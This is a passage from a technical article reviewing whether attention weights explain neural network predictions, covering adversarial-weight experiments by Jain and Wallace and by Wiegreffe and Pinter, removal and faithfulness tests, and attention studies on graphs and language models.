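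In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out in the attention plot, and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on the predictions for many other texts across the datasets, even when a single word had a very large weight. The clearest exception was the diabetes data, where shuffling often changed the prediction considerably when the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

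They then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the output nearly unchanged. For classification, the output could change by at most 0.01, and for question answering by 0.05. The search measured the difference between the original weights α and the new weights β by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ_j α_j log(α_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j β_j log(β_j / m_j), where m_j = (α_j + β_j)/2

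This is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets have no word in common.

The search often found weights that differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. For the film review, it found weights that favoured the word "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same probability of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a plot that highlights "waste" is misleading. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights included a large one. The diabetes task was again an exception for patients with the disease.

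The experiment's results look more dramatic than they are, partly because the tolerance applies to probabilities, which hardly change when a model is confident. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a class score of 6.9, and 0.989 to 4.5. An adversary can therefore reduce the class score by a third and stay within the tolerance.

The experiment also moves weight between positions without removing any words. If the LSTM has already carried information about "waste" into the vector at "was", a prediction based on "was" still depends on "waste". The result shows only that the model didn't need a large weight on the position of "waste". Showing that the word was unimportant would require changing the text.

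### Can the weights vary freely?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement experiments. They argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because a component trained together with all the others computes them from the text. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that computation by replacing the weights directly. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the adversarial weights. The search for those weights also treated each text separately. On IMDb, it could adjust an average of 179 weights per text and had to preserve only one output number, so its success was hardly surprising.

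Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that the attention component might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. According to the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), Ju and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that a model with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model, which makes the manipulation meaningless.

The objection to replacing a trained model's attention weights holds for some questions but not others. Finding out whether a different but equally good model would highlight other words does require training such a model. But changing the weights directly is a reasonable way to test whether a particular prediction depends on how the weight is distributed. A large change in the output would be ambiguous, because weights the model would not normally produce could disrupt it for reasons unrelated to which inputs matter.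 The objection has much less force when the output stays the same.

### Equal weights

In the first of their four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether a model needs attention at all. They trained the same LSTM with all attention weights fixed to be equal and compared its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, with the ordinary model's.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
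| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets, learned attention made almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their other tests, keeping SST as a borderline case. By this standard, Cora would be a doubtful test of graph attention, because GAT does only slightly better on it than a network without attention.

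A model can come to rely on attention even when its task doesn't require it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared models trained with equal attention weights from the start with models trained normally and given equal weights afterwards. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points in the first case and by 6.3 in the second. On Yelp reviews, it fell by 0.5 and 6.3. The normally trained models depended on their learned weights, even though models trained without them were nearly as accurate. On AG News, both losses were below one point.

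If a model trained with equal weights does as well as one that learns its attention weights, the dataset can't show that attention is useful, and the weights of any particular model need a separate test. Dropping such datasets also makes attention seem safer to rely on than it is in practice. Someone who trains an attention model to sort news articles will still get weights that single out some words, usually without having trained a second model with equal weights to check whether the learned weights matter.

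### Random seeds and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter's second test measures how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained the ordinary model eight times with different random seeds, which set its starting parameters, and compared the resulting attention weights with the original model's. The weights hardly changed on SST, but on the diabetes data they varied widely for patients without the disease. Finding very different weights for those patients is therefore weak evidence of how easily an adversary can manipulate the model.

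To meet their own objection, they also trained an adversarial model from end to end. It had to imitate the original model's predictions on all texts while producing different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and α_a are the adversary's prediction and weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are the original model's. TVD is the total variation distance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the adversary's weights move away from the original ones. A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights.

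On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries whose attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original model's, with F1 scores within 0.01 of the original's. The weights differed considerably, but less than in the search for individual texts, which often reached near-maximal divergence. For a review that praises the "brilliant and moving performances" of two actors, that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread noticeable weight over several words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of the datasets, but that the original experiment greatly exaggerated how easy.

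Their full results support Jain and Wallace more than this suggests, at least for film reviews. With a larger λ, the IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, and its F1 score was still 0.888, compared with 0.902 for the original. On SST, a divergence of 0.653 came with a score of 0.811, compared with 0.831. Attention was hardest to manipulate on Diabetes, where the model needed it most. A divergence of 0.646 lowered the score there from 0.775 to 0.690, slightly below the score with equal weights.

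When λ was zero, so that training did not push the weights apart, the average divergence stayed below 0.1 on every dataset. A model trained to give the same predictions as another model thus tends to end up with similar weights unless training deliberately prevents it. This makes it less of a concern that ordinary models might behave like the adversaries. But two models could also have similar weights because they were trained in similar ways, and not because the weights show what either prediction depends on.

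### Borrowed weights in a simpler network

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM, which mixes information between words, with a small network that processes each word alone and combines the results using weights fixed in advance for each text. If the LSTM's weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table shows the network's F1 scores with different weights. The adversarial weights came from adversarial LSTMs trained with λ = 0.001, whose own F1 scores are in the last row.

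| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the small network learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Adversarial LSTM's own predictions | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights gave better results than the small network's own weights on every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary and captures something about word importance that carries over to other models. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes the improvement as significant, but it was less than 0.02 on every dataset except diabetes. The gain over equal weights was 0.349 for diabetes and between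 0.012 and 0.058 for the other datasets.

This shows that the weights contain information about the right answer, but not that the LSTM's prediction depended on the highlighted words. The LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text. If it has already identified a mixed review as positive, for example, it could put its weight on the positive words. The small network would then benefit from that identification, whether or not those words led to it.

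The adversarial weights did badly except on the anaemia data, where they were closer to the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the adversarial and original weights therefore can't be equally good explanations. This is convincing as a claim about which weights mark useful words, but the last row shows a further problem. On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM predicted as well as the ordinary one, yet the small network did worse with the adversarial LSTM's weights than with equal weights. So a model can predict well even when its largest weights fall on words that are little use by themselves, presumably because the LSTM has carried the necessary information to those positions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's weights are like this. Bibal and colleagues report that researchers have also trained models to give little attention to inputs that the models still rely on.

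### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection was that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one. In their view, finding another explanation doesn't make attention a less plausible one, but they accepted that it matters when judging whether attention is a faithful one.

According to the formulas for a single attention layer, many weightings give the same output in two situations. In the first, every word has the same projected value u, for instance because a recurrent network has encoded the same prediction at every position. Large weights on a few words would then wrongly suggest that those words differ from the rest.

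In the second case, the words have different values that happen to balance, as in the earlier example with values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The actual weights still affect the result of removing a word.

Shuffling the weights can distinguish these two situations. No shuffle changes the output in the first, while four of the six possible orders change it by 0.7 in the second. An adversarial search succeeds in both because it looks for the rare combinations of weights that leave the output unchanged. The shuffling experiment is therefore stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than the adversarial one, although the adversarial weights received most of the criticism.

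Whether attention weights are an adequate explanation depends partly on the explanation's purpose. Jain and Wallace would want a model to highlight all the plausible reasons for its prediction, but acknowledged that others might be satisfied with a sufficient set. A selection of edges that is enough to reproduce a prediction may be adequate for summarising a large graph, but not for finding every edge that matters or concluding that the discarded edges don't matter.

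Jain and Wiegreffe later reviewed the exchange in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), where they recalled Jain's reply to the two objections. Jain agreed that weights belong to a model, but asked why researchers then show plots for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used, a question that no experiment in the original exchange answers.

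They agree that both searches found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that how useful attention is as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They also warn that faithfulness is hard to evaluate without known correct answers. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of the second paper, had already cautioned against taking the same position in every case.

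Bibal and colleagues found that later contributions were hard to compare, because most used only one or two tasks and the models and input representations differed. They also report a more fundamental criticism by Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention weights alone can't be causal explanations because their effect can't be isolated from the rest of the model. This is a good reason not to interpret weights without the value vectors, but a less convincing argument against causal tests, since an experimenter can hold the other components fixed and measure the effect of changing the weights. Bibal and colleagues consider how to evaluate faithfulness an open question, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the wider debate as unlikely to end soon.

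### Tasks with two texts

The original experiments mostly involved classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention is more meaningful when the score also depends on a second text or on the state of a translation model. In single-text classification, the attention layer compares every word with the same learned vector, so they described it as a gate that lets some words through and holds others back, and concluded that its weights don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. The comparison is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a gate that blocks most words could still be a good guide to what the prediction depended on.

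When they trained models with equal attention weights, accuracy fell by 1 percentage point or less on the four single-text datasets, but by 41.8 points on SNLI and 30.8 points on CNN question answering.

When equal attention weights replaced the learned ones, the accuracy of Vashishth and colleagues' SNLI model fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. They describe a classifier that receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's word vectors. The second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights, so equal weights remove its influence completely. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues passed both sentences to the classifier directly, and their LSTM reached 80.4% on SNLI with equal weights and 80.7% with learned ones. Vashishth and colleagues' model therefore needed learned weights because of how its parts were connected,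 not because the task required them.

Translation provides better evidence, because a model with equal weights still receives an average of the whole source sentence. Vashishth and colleagues tested this on Multi30k, a set of English and German image descriptions, and measured quality by BLEU, which counts overlaps with human translations. One model scored 31.3 with learned weights, 20.9 when trained with equal weights, and 1.9 when they imposed equal weights after training. A translation model needs different source words at each step, but equal weights give it the same average every time.

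### Replacing weights in transformers

In a transformer, attention is also how tokens exchange information, so replacing the weights disrupts much more than a final summary. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, one layer after another, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Neely and colleagues compared DistilBERT's accuracy with learned and equal weights:

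| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora (question pairs) | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| SST (single sentences) | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| IMDb (single reviews) | 89.0% | 87.9% |

Attention clearly matters for comparing two texts, but models can classify film reviews well without it. Even a large drop in performance when the weights are replaced shows only that the model needs the weights as a whole, not whether the largest ones matter most. To support a ranking of tokens or edges, an experiment has to show that changing larger weights has larger effects.

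*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies a more specific test to the language models GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2. It first verifies that an intervention has redistributed 16% to 24% of the attention, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. If behaviour doesn't change, the first check shows that this isn't simply because the intervention failed. The second check is needed because otherwise any disruption could count as evidence that attention matters.

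The adversarial experiments found different attention weights that gave the same prediction. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models and found that they can have very similar attention and still depend on their inputs differently. The squared correlations between the models' attention ranged from 0.747 to 0.984, but when parts of the input were removed, the models' responses were similar only in size, not in direction.

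The same study found that the scores depended strongly on the rule for combining weights. Average and maximum attention had squared correlations of about 0.67 to 0.96 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.054 with rollout, so a test of either one is little evidence about rollout. The problem is worse in large models, which have more weights to combine. Jain and Wiegreffe estimate that a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads has about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens, one for each token in each head. They no longer consider attention very useful for explaining individual predictions on the varied tasks that such models now perform, but they still think it is important for understanding how transformers work in general.

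## Experiments that remove inputs or edges

Replacing all the weights shows whether a model depends on attention, but someone who keeps only the edges above a threshold needs to know whether those edges matter. A removal test checks this by removing inputs or edges from a trained model in order of attention weight, highest first, and measuring how much the output changes. Removing the same number at random gives a baseline, and removing them in a different order, such as by gradient, shows whether another ranking better identifies the ones that matter.

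Researchers can delete a word from the text and rerun the model, or they can keep the text, set the word's attention weight to zero and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. Deletion measures the importance of the word, while zeroing measures the importance of the edge between the word's position and the attention output. The results can differ a great deal in a model with a recurrent network, because zeroing the weight at a word's position doesn't remove what the network has carried from that word to other positions.

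In a graph network, deleting an edge amounts to zeroing its attention weight in every head and layer and rescaling the remaining weights. Deleting a node also removes all its edges, so it has a larger effect.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for removal tests on text. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and r is the set of selected words, then

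comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the selected words weakens the prediction. Lower sufficiency scores are better, despite the name, because a low score means that the selected words alone are enough to reproduce the prediction.

A selection can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.95 that a review containing both "superb" and "brilliant" is positive. If the selection is only "superb", deleting it might lower the probability to 0.93, for a comprehensiveness of 0.02. Keeping only that word might give 0.92, for a sufficiency of 0.03. The selection is enough for the prediction but misses half of the evidence. Deleting both words might lower the probability to 0.55, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.40.

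To score a whole ranking, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They tested classifiers with an attention layer on top of an LSTM, on seven datasets. The table gives the average comprehensiveness for the five datasets where BERT supplied the LSTM's word vectors. FEVER contains claims to check against a text, MultiRC tests reading comprehension, CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and e-SNLI is a version of SNLI.

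| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention did clearly better than random selection on the film reviews, but its lead was at most 0.024 on the other four datasets. On e-SNLI, the words with the largest weights preserved the prediction less well than random words, with a sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better).

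LIME has a large lead partly because it estimates how the output changes when words are missing, which is almost exactly what comprehensiveness measures. Gradients don't have this advantage, but they still had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets.

Like Jain and Wallace, DeYoung and colleagues suspect that attention does badly because the network mixes information between words before the attention layer. Zeroing the weights inside that layer avoids the problem, so attention should do better on that test.

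### How many weights have to go

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran this easier test. They trained 24 text classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or to predict one of five or ten ratings for reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the models used a hierarchical design, with one attention layer that combines words into sentences and another that combines sentences into a document. The other half had a single attention layer over all the words. Before attention, a model either ran a recurrent network over the whole sequence, mixed each vector only with its close neighbours, or did no mixing.

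*Is Attention Interpretable?* zeroed weights in the last attention layer and rescaled the others, because otherwise the layer's output would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened during training. The table gives its figures for how often zeroing a single sentence's weight changed the predicted class in the hierarchical models with recurrent networks.

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Highest weight removed | Random other weight removed |
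|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the highest weight was two to five times as likely to change the decision as removing a random one, so the weights carry some information about importance. But removing the sentence with the most attention left about 90% of decisions unchanged, even in Amazon reviews, which average only four sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision.

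They also compared how much each removal changed the class probabilities. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed them more than removing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. According to the formula for removing one edge, this can happen when the value vector is close to the average.

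In a second experiment, Serrano and Smith removed weights from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and with ranking by the product of gradient and weight. In the single-layer linear model, the gradient ranks weights by u_j and the product ranks them by the contribution α_j u_j.

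Removing inputs in order of attention often took fewer removals than removing them in random order, but more than removing them in order of the gradient. In each of the 16 models that mixed information before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of those models, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts. Ordering by the product of attention and the gradient often took slightly fewer removals than ordering by the gradient alone.

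In the models with a recurrent network and a single attention layer, changing the decision meant removing many weights, often a large share of them, whichever ranking was used. The texts usually had hundreds of tokens. A short list of highly weighted words would have explained these predictions poorly, since the model could reach the same decision without those words.

The number of removals dropped sharply in models that mixed each word only with its neighbours, and dropped further in models without mixing. In the models without mixing, attention was about as good as the gradient or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace found with their feedforward model, and supports the view that recurrent networks spread the evidence over many positions.

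In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing only the item with the highest gradient. In all 24, removing the item with the highest product of attention weight and gradient changed it more often than removing the item with the highest attention weight. The overall advantage of gradients therefore comes from cases that require several removals.

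### Support and opposition

Counting how many items must be removed before the decision changes puts attention at a disadvantage, because attention weights don't distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. Suppose three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and u values of −1, 2 and 1. The class score is the weighted sum, 0.3, and the model predicts the class when the score is positive.

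| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| u | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Class score after removal | 1.60 | −0.43 | 0.125 |
| Change | +1.30 | −0.73 | −0.175 |

Attention ranks the three items correctly by the size of their effect. Removing them in that order doesn't change the decision while any item is left, because item 1 opposes the prediction and removing it makes the model more certain. Removing items in gradient order starts with item 2 and changes the decision immediately. If many items must be removed in attention order before the decision changes in Serrano and Smith's experiment, the items with the most attention may therefore be unimportant, or they may be important but oppose the prediction.

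In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) separately tested whether the sign of an input's score matches the direction of its effect on the prediction. Their test removes the input with the largest score in absolute value. Removing an input with a positive score should lower the probability of the predicted class, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. If the probability moves the other way, the explanation fails the test. They averaged the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the input, setting the attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

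They ran the test on nine datasets with LSTMs, convolutional networks, transformers and other attention models. The table shows the share of violations for Yelp reviews, AG News articles and VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × absolute value of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
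| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

If removing an input raised or lowered the probability at random, about half of the cases would be violations, so the 40% for attention on VQA 2.0 is not far below chance. But the test counts even tiny increases in probability, so some violations are trivial.

Liu and colleagues attribute the violations to attention weights having no sign, and adding only the sign of the gradient does reduce violations considerably. But the scores in the third row of the table are also always positive, and they still cut the violations on AG News from 0.28 to 0.07. The absolute gradient in these scores changes which input ranks first, and inputs with a large effect probably support the predicted class more often than not. So attention's violations arise partly from ranking the wrong input first and partly from lacking a sign.

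Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying attention weights by the lengths of vectors. The resulting score can't be negative either, and it did about as badly as plain attention. Violations also became more common with almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers.

Whether a violation matters depends on how people use the selected edges. An edge that strongly opposes the prediction belongs on a list of edges that affect it, but not on a list of reasons for it. A plot of attention weights looks the same whichever list the reader wants.

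### Removal tests on graphs

Graph studies have mostly removed a fixed share of the nodes or edges and measured the loss. In *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023) tested SEM-GAT, a network that estimates how a vehicle moved between two lidar scans. Its nodes are points in the scans, and some of its edges join points that may be the same spot seen twice. When the system aligns the scans, it uses the last layer's attention weights directly as confidence values for these matches, so they are closer to the output than attention weights in most classifiers.

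Panagiotaki and colleagues averaged the attention weights by type of object on 11 recorded drives. Poles, sidewalks and fences had the highest averages. The researchers then removed all points of either the three highest-ranking types or three random types, and measured how much the error in the system's estimate of movement changed. They added the change in degrees of rotation to the change in metres of distance. On two drives, the system could not estimate the movement at all without the top three types. On eight of the other nine, removing the top three types changed the error more than removing random types did, for example by 0.026 against 0.001 on drive 05.

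The random types are an uneven baseline, because they can contain far more or far fewer points than the top three. On drive 07, the random types were bicycles, traffic signs and rarer vehicles, and removing them changed almost nothing. On drive 00, they were vegetation, tree trunks and terrain, and removing them had a larger effect than removing the top three (0.015 versus 0.010).

Panagiotaki and colleagues recognise that the number of points affects the results for large sets, so they rely mainly on removing one type at a time. They report a strong correlation between changes in the error and changes in the distribution of attention, and take this as proof that attention weights are valid indicators of importance. The results don't prove this, because the three highest-ranking types had almost identical effects on each drive and weren't compared with a random single type. On four drives,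 removing one of these types also changed the error more than removing all three together, which is hard to explain if the change in error measures how much a type matters.

They also kept the points but set the weights of their matches to zero in the last layer. The changes were nearly the same as when they removed the points, at 0.025 and 0.024 for the top three types on drive 04. This suggests that the points affect the result mostly through the final matching.

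A medical study, *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* (Kang, Elisabet and colleagues, 2026), has a better baseline. It used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain with light sensors on the forehead. Each person's graph has 48 measurement channels as nodes. An edge joins two channels if the irregularity of their signals has a correlation of at least 0.3 or at most −0.3. A GAT classifies people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, with an F1 score of 0.846, averaged over the three groups.

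Kang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over heads and removed the 10% of edges with the highest averages, which lowered the F1 score by 0.231. Removing the same number of edges at random lowered it by 0.026 on average over 1,000 trials. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), and they conclude that attention correctly identified the connections that the classification depends on.

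The test shows that the model depended much more on this group of edges than on a typical group of the same size. The reason is less certain, because the top 10% may include many edges into channels with few neighbours, which have larger attention weights on their edges. Removing those edges could cut a channel off from the rest of the graph, which random removal would rarely do. Drawing the random edges from the same neighbourhoods would rule out this explanation.

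Kang and colleagues also trained the model five times on different parts of the data, and the selected edges changed a lot. They compared the sets of important edges by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.104. For sets of equal size, only about 19% of the edges in one set would also appear in another. A model can depend on its highly weighted edges even though a second model, trained for the same task, depends on others. A removal test on one model therefore can't show that an edge is a marker of the disease. To find markers, Kang and colleagues look for edges that appear in at least three of the five sets.

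### Attention with exact zeros

Because softmax weights are always positive, the threshold is always someone's choice. In *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) let the model make this choice. They replace the softmax with a function that has an adjustable parameter q:

α_ij = z_ij / Σ_k z_ik, where z_ij = max(0, 1 + (q − 1)(e_ij − e_max))^(1/(q−1))

Here e_max is the highest score in the neighbourhood. As q approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax. If q is above 1, every edge whose score is at least 1/(q − 1) below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero. With q = 2, scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 give weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while softmax would give 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The model learns q along with its other parameters, either as one value shared across a head, layer or network, or as a separate value for each edge.

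With a single shared q, the model kept q at 1 on six of eight datasets, including Cora, and set no attention weights to zero. The main exception was Roman-Empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article in which only 5% of edges join words with the same label. On that dataset, the version with one q per head learned an average q of 1.8 and set 42% of its attention weights to zero.

Da Costa and Modenesi then changed the trained model's attention without retraining it. They restored the dropped edges by setting q back to 1. As a control, they dropped random edges in each neighbourhood at the same rate.

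| Attention in the trained model | Accuracy on Roman-Empire |
|---|---|
| Edges dropped by the model | 72.4% |
| All edges restored | 65.4% |
| Random edges dropped | 59.4% |

It clearly matters which edges the trained model drops. There is much weaker evidence for the further conclusion that these are the edges that would mislead the model.

Setting q to 1 also changes the weights of the edges the model had kept, and the later parts of the network were trained with the old weights. Models trained with softmax from the start reached about 71%, even though they never dropped an edge. If the dropped edges were harmful in themselves, these models should have been less accurate too. Most of the seven-point loss therefore probably comes from running the model with an attention function it wasn't trained for. A model with softmax and a learned scaling factor for each edge reached 73.8%, so high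 accuracy on this dataset doesn't require exact zeros.

The random control has a similar weakness. In this model, a node's own features reach the next layer only through its connection to itself, which is part of its neighbourhood. If the random selection can drop this connection, it can remove the node's own features, which the trained model would have learned to avoid.

Da Costa and Modenesi also checked whether the two words joined by an edge had the same label. Among edges that every head dropped, they did in 9.3% of cases in the first layer and 1.0% in the second, compared with about 43.5% among the edges that survived. The 43.5% can't describe ordinary edges alone, because only 5% of those in the graph join words with the same label. It probably also counts each node's connection to itself, which always joins identical labels. Compared with 5%, the figures for the dropped edges are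 unremarkable, and they rest on only 27 and 78 labelled edges per training run.

Although each head set roughly 40% of its weights to zero, only 0.1% to 0.3% of edges had a weight of zero in every head, because the heads dropped different edges. An edge with a weight of zero in one head contributes nothing to that head's output, whereas an edge whose softmax weight falls below a threshold may still contribute. But the edge with zero weight nearly always contributes through another head, so removing it from the graph could change the prediction.

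On Amazon-Ratings, the only other dataset where q changed, the model set 1% to 3% of its weights to zero. Dropping random edges at the same rate gave the same accuracy, so there is no evidence that the model selected edges better than chance.

### Routes to a language model's answer

In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) apply a removal test to language models. They score each edge in each head by its attention weight times the length of its value vector, a simpler version of the norm Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. They leave out edges from the first token, which is usually an attention sink, and edges from a token to itself. Starting at the position where the model produces its answer, they keep the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, move to the tokens those edges come from, and repeat this for up to four steps.

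They tested the selection on two well-studied tasks. In induction, the model has to continue a repeated pattern, for example by completing "The cat sat. The cat" with "sat". In indirect object identification (IOI), it has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For each of 100 prompts per task and model, they set the selected weights to zero and rescaled the rest. They compared the fall in the correct answer's score with the average fall for ten random sets containing the same number of weights. For IOI, the score is the correct name's lead over the other name.

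| Task and model | Average edges removed | Fall, selected edges | Fall, random edges | Prompts where the selection did no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction, GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction, Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

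The differences are large, but random edges are an easy baseline. Most edges in a language model have very small weights, so removing a random set removes hardly any attention. Many edges can't affect the answer. In the last layer, for example, only edges into the position that produces the answer can affect it. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that their selection removes far more attention than the random sets, and that a control that removed equal attention would reduce the gap by an unknown amount.

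Even so, the method takes little compute to find candidates. It needs one run of the model, whereas testing every head of GPT-2 Small separately takes 145. Adding the length of the value vector improved the ranking only slightly over plain attention weights, so for these tasks most of the useful information seems to come from the weights and the backward search.

### Inputs unlike the training data

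The main objection to removal tests is that they give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A classifier trained on complete reviews may react unpredictably to a review with half of its words missing. Its confidence could fall because the evidence is gone or because the text no longer looks like a review. For this reason, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that tests should use altered inputs that still resemble the training data.

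How serious the problem is depends on what researchers remove. Papers in Cora have very different numbers of citations, so a paper with one fewer is an ordinary input. Removing nearly half of every neighbourhood, as in the random control on Roman-Empire, is much more likely to produce graphs the model can't handle. Rescaling the weights helps with one part of the problem, the shrinking output. Using several kinds of removal, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on the oddities of any one kind.

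*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a more thorough reply, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). This procedure removes the top-ranked inputs from every example in the dataset, trains new models on the result and measures their accuracy. The new models have seen incomplete inputs during training, so a loss of accuracy shows that useful information was removed.

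However, retraining changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the accuracy of retrained models indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas a test on the original model concerns that model. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on "superb" in reviews that also contain "brilliant". Once "superb" is removed, a retrained model can learn to use "brilliant" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would rate "superb" as unimportant even though the original model depended on it. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy may not fall until all redundant inputs are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias related to how blurry an importance map is, so a good ROAR score doesn't necessarily mean a faithful explanation.

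For questions about one model, a matched random control, which removes randomly chosen edges instead of the selected ones, is usually more useful. If both removals make the input equally unusual, any extra loss from removing the selected edges must be due to which edges were removed. The random edges should match the selected ones in number, come from the same layers and from neighbourhoods of similar size, and be in places where they can affect the output.

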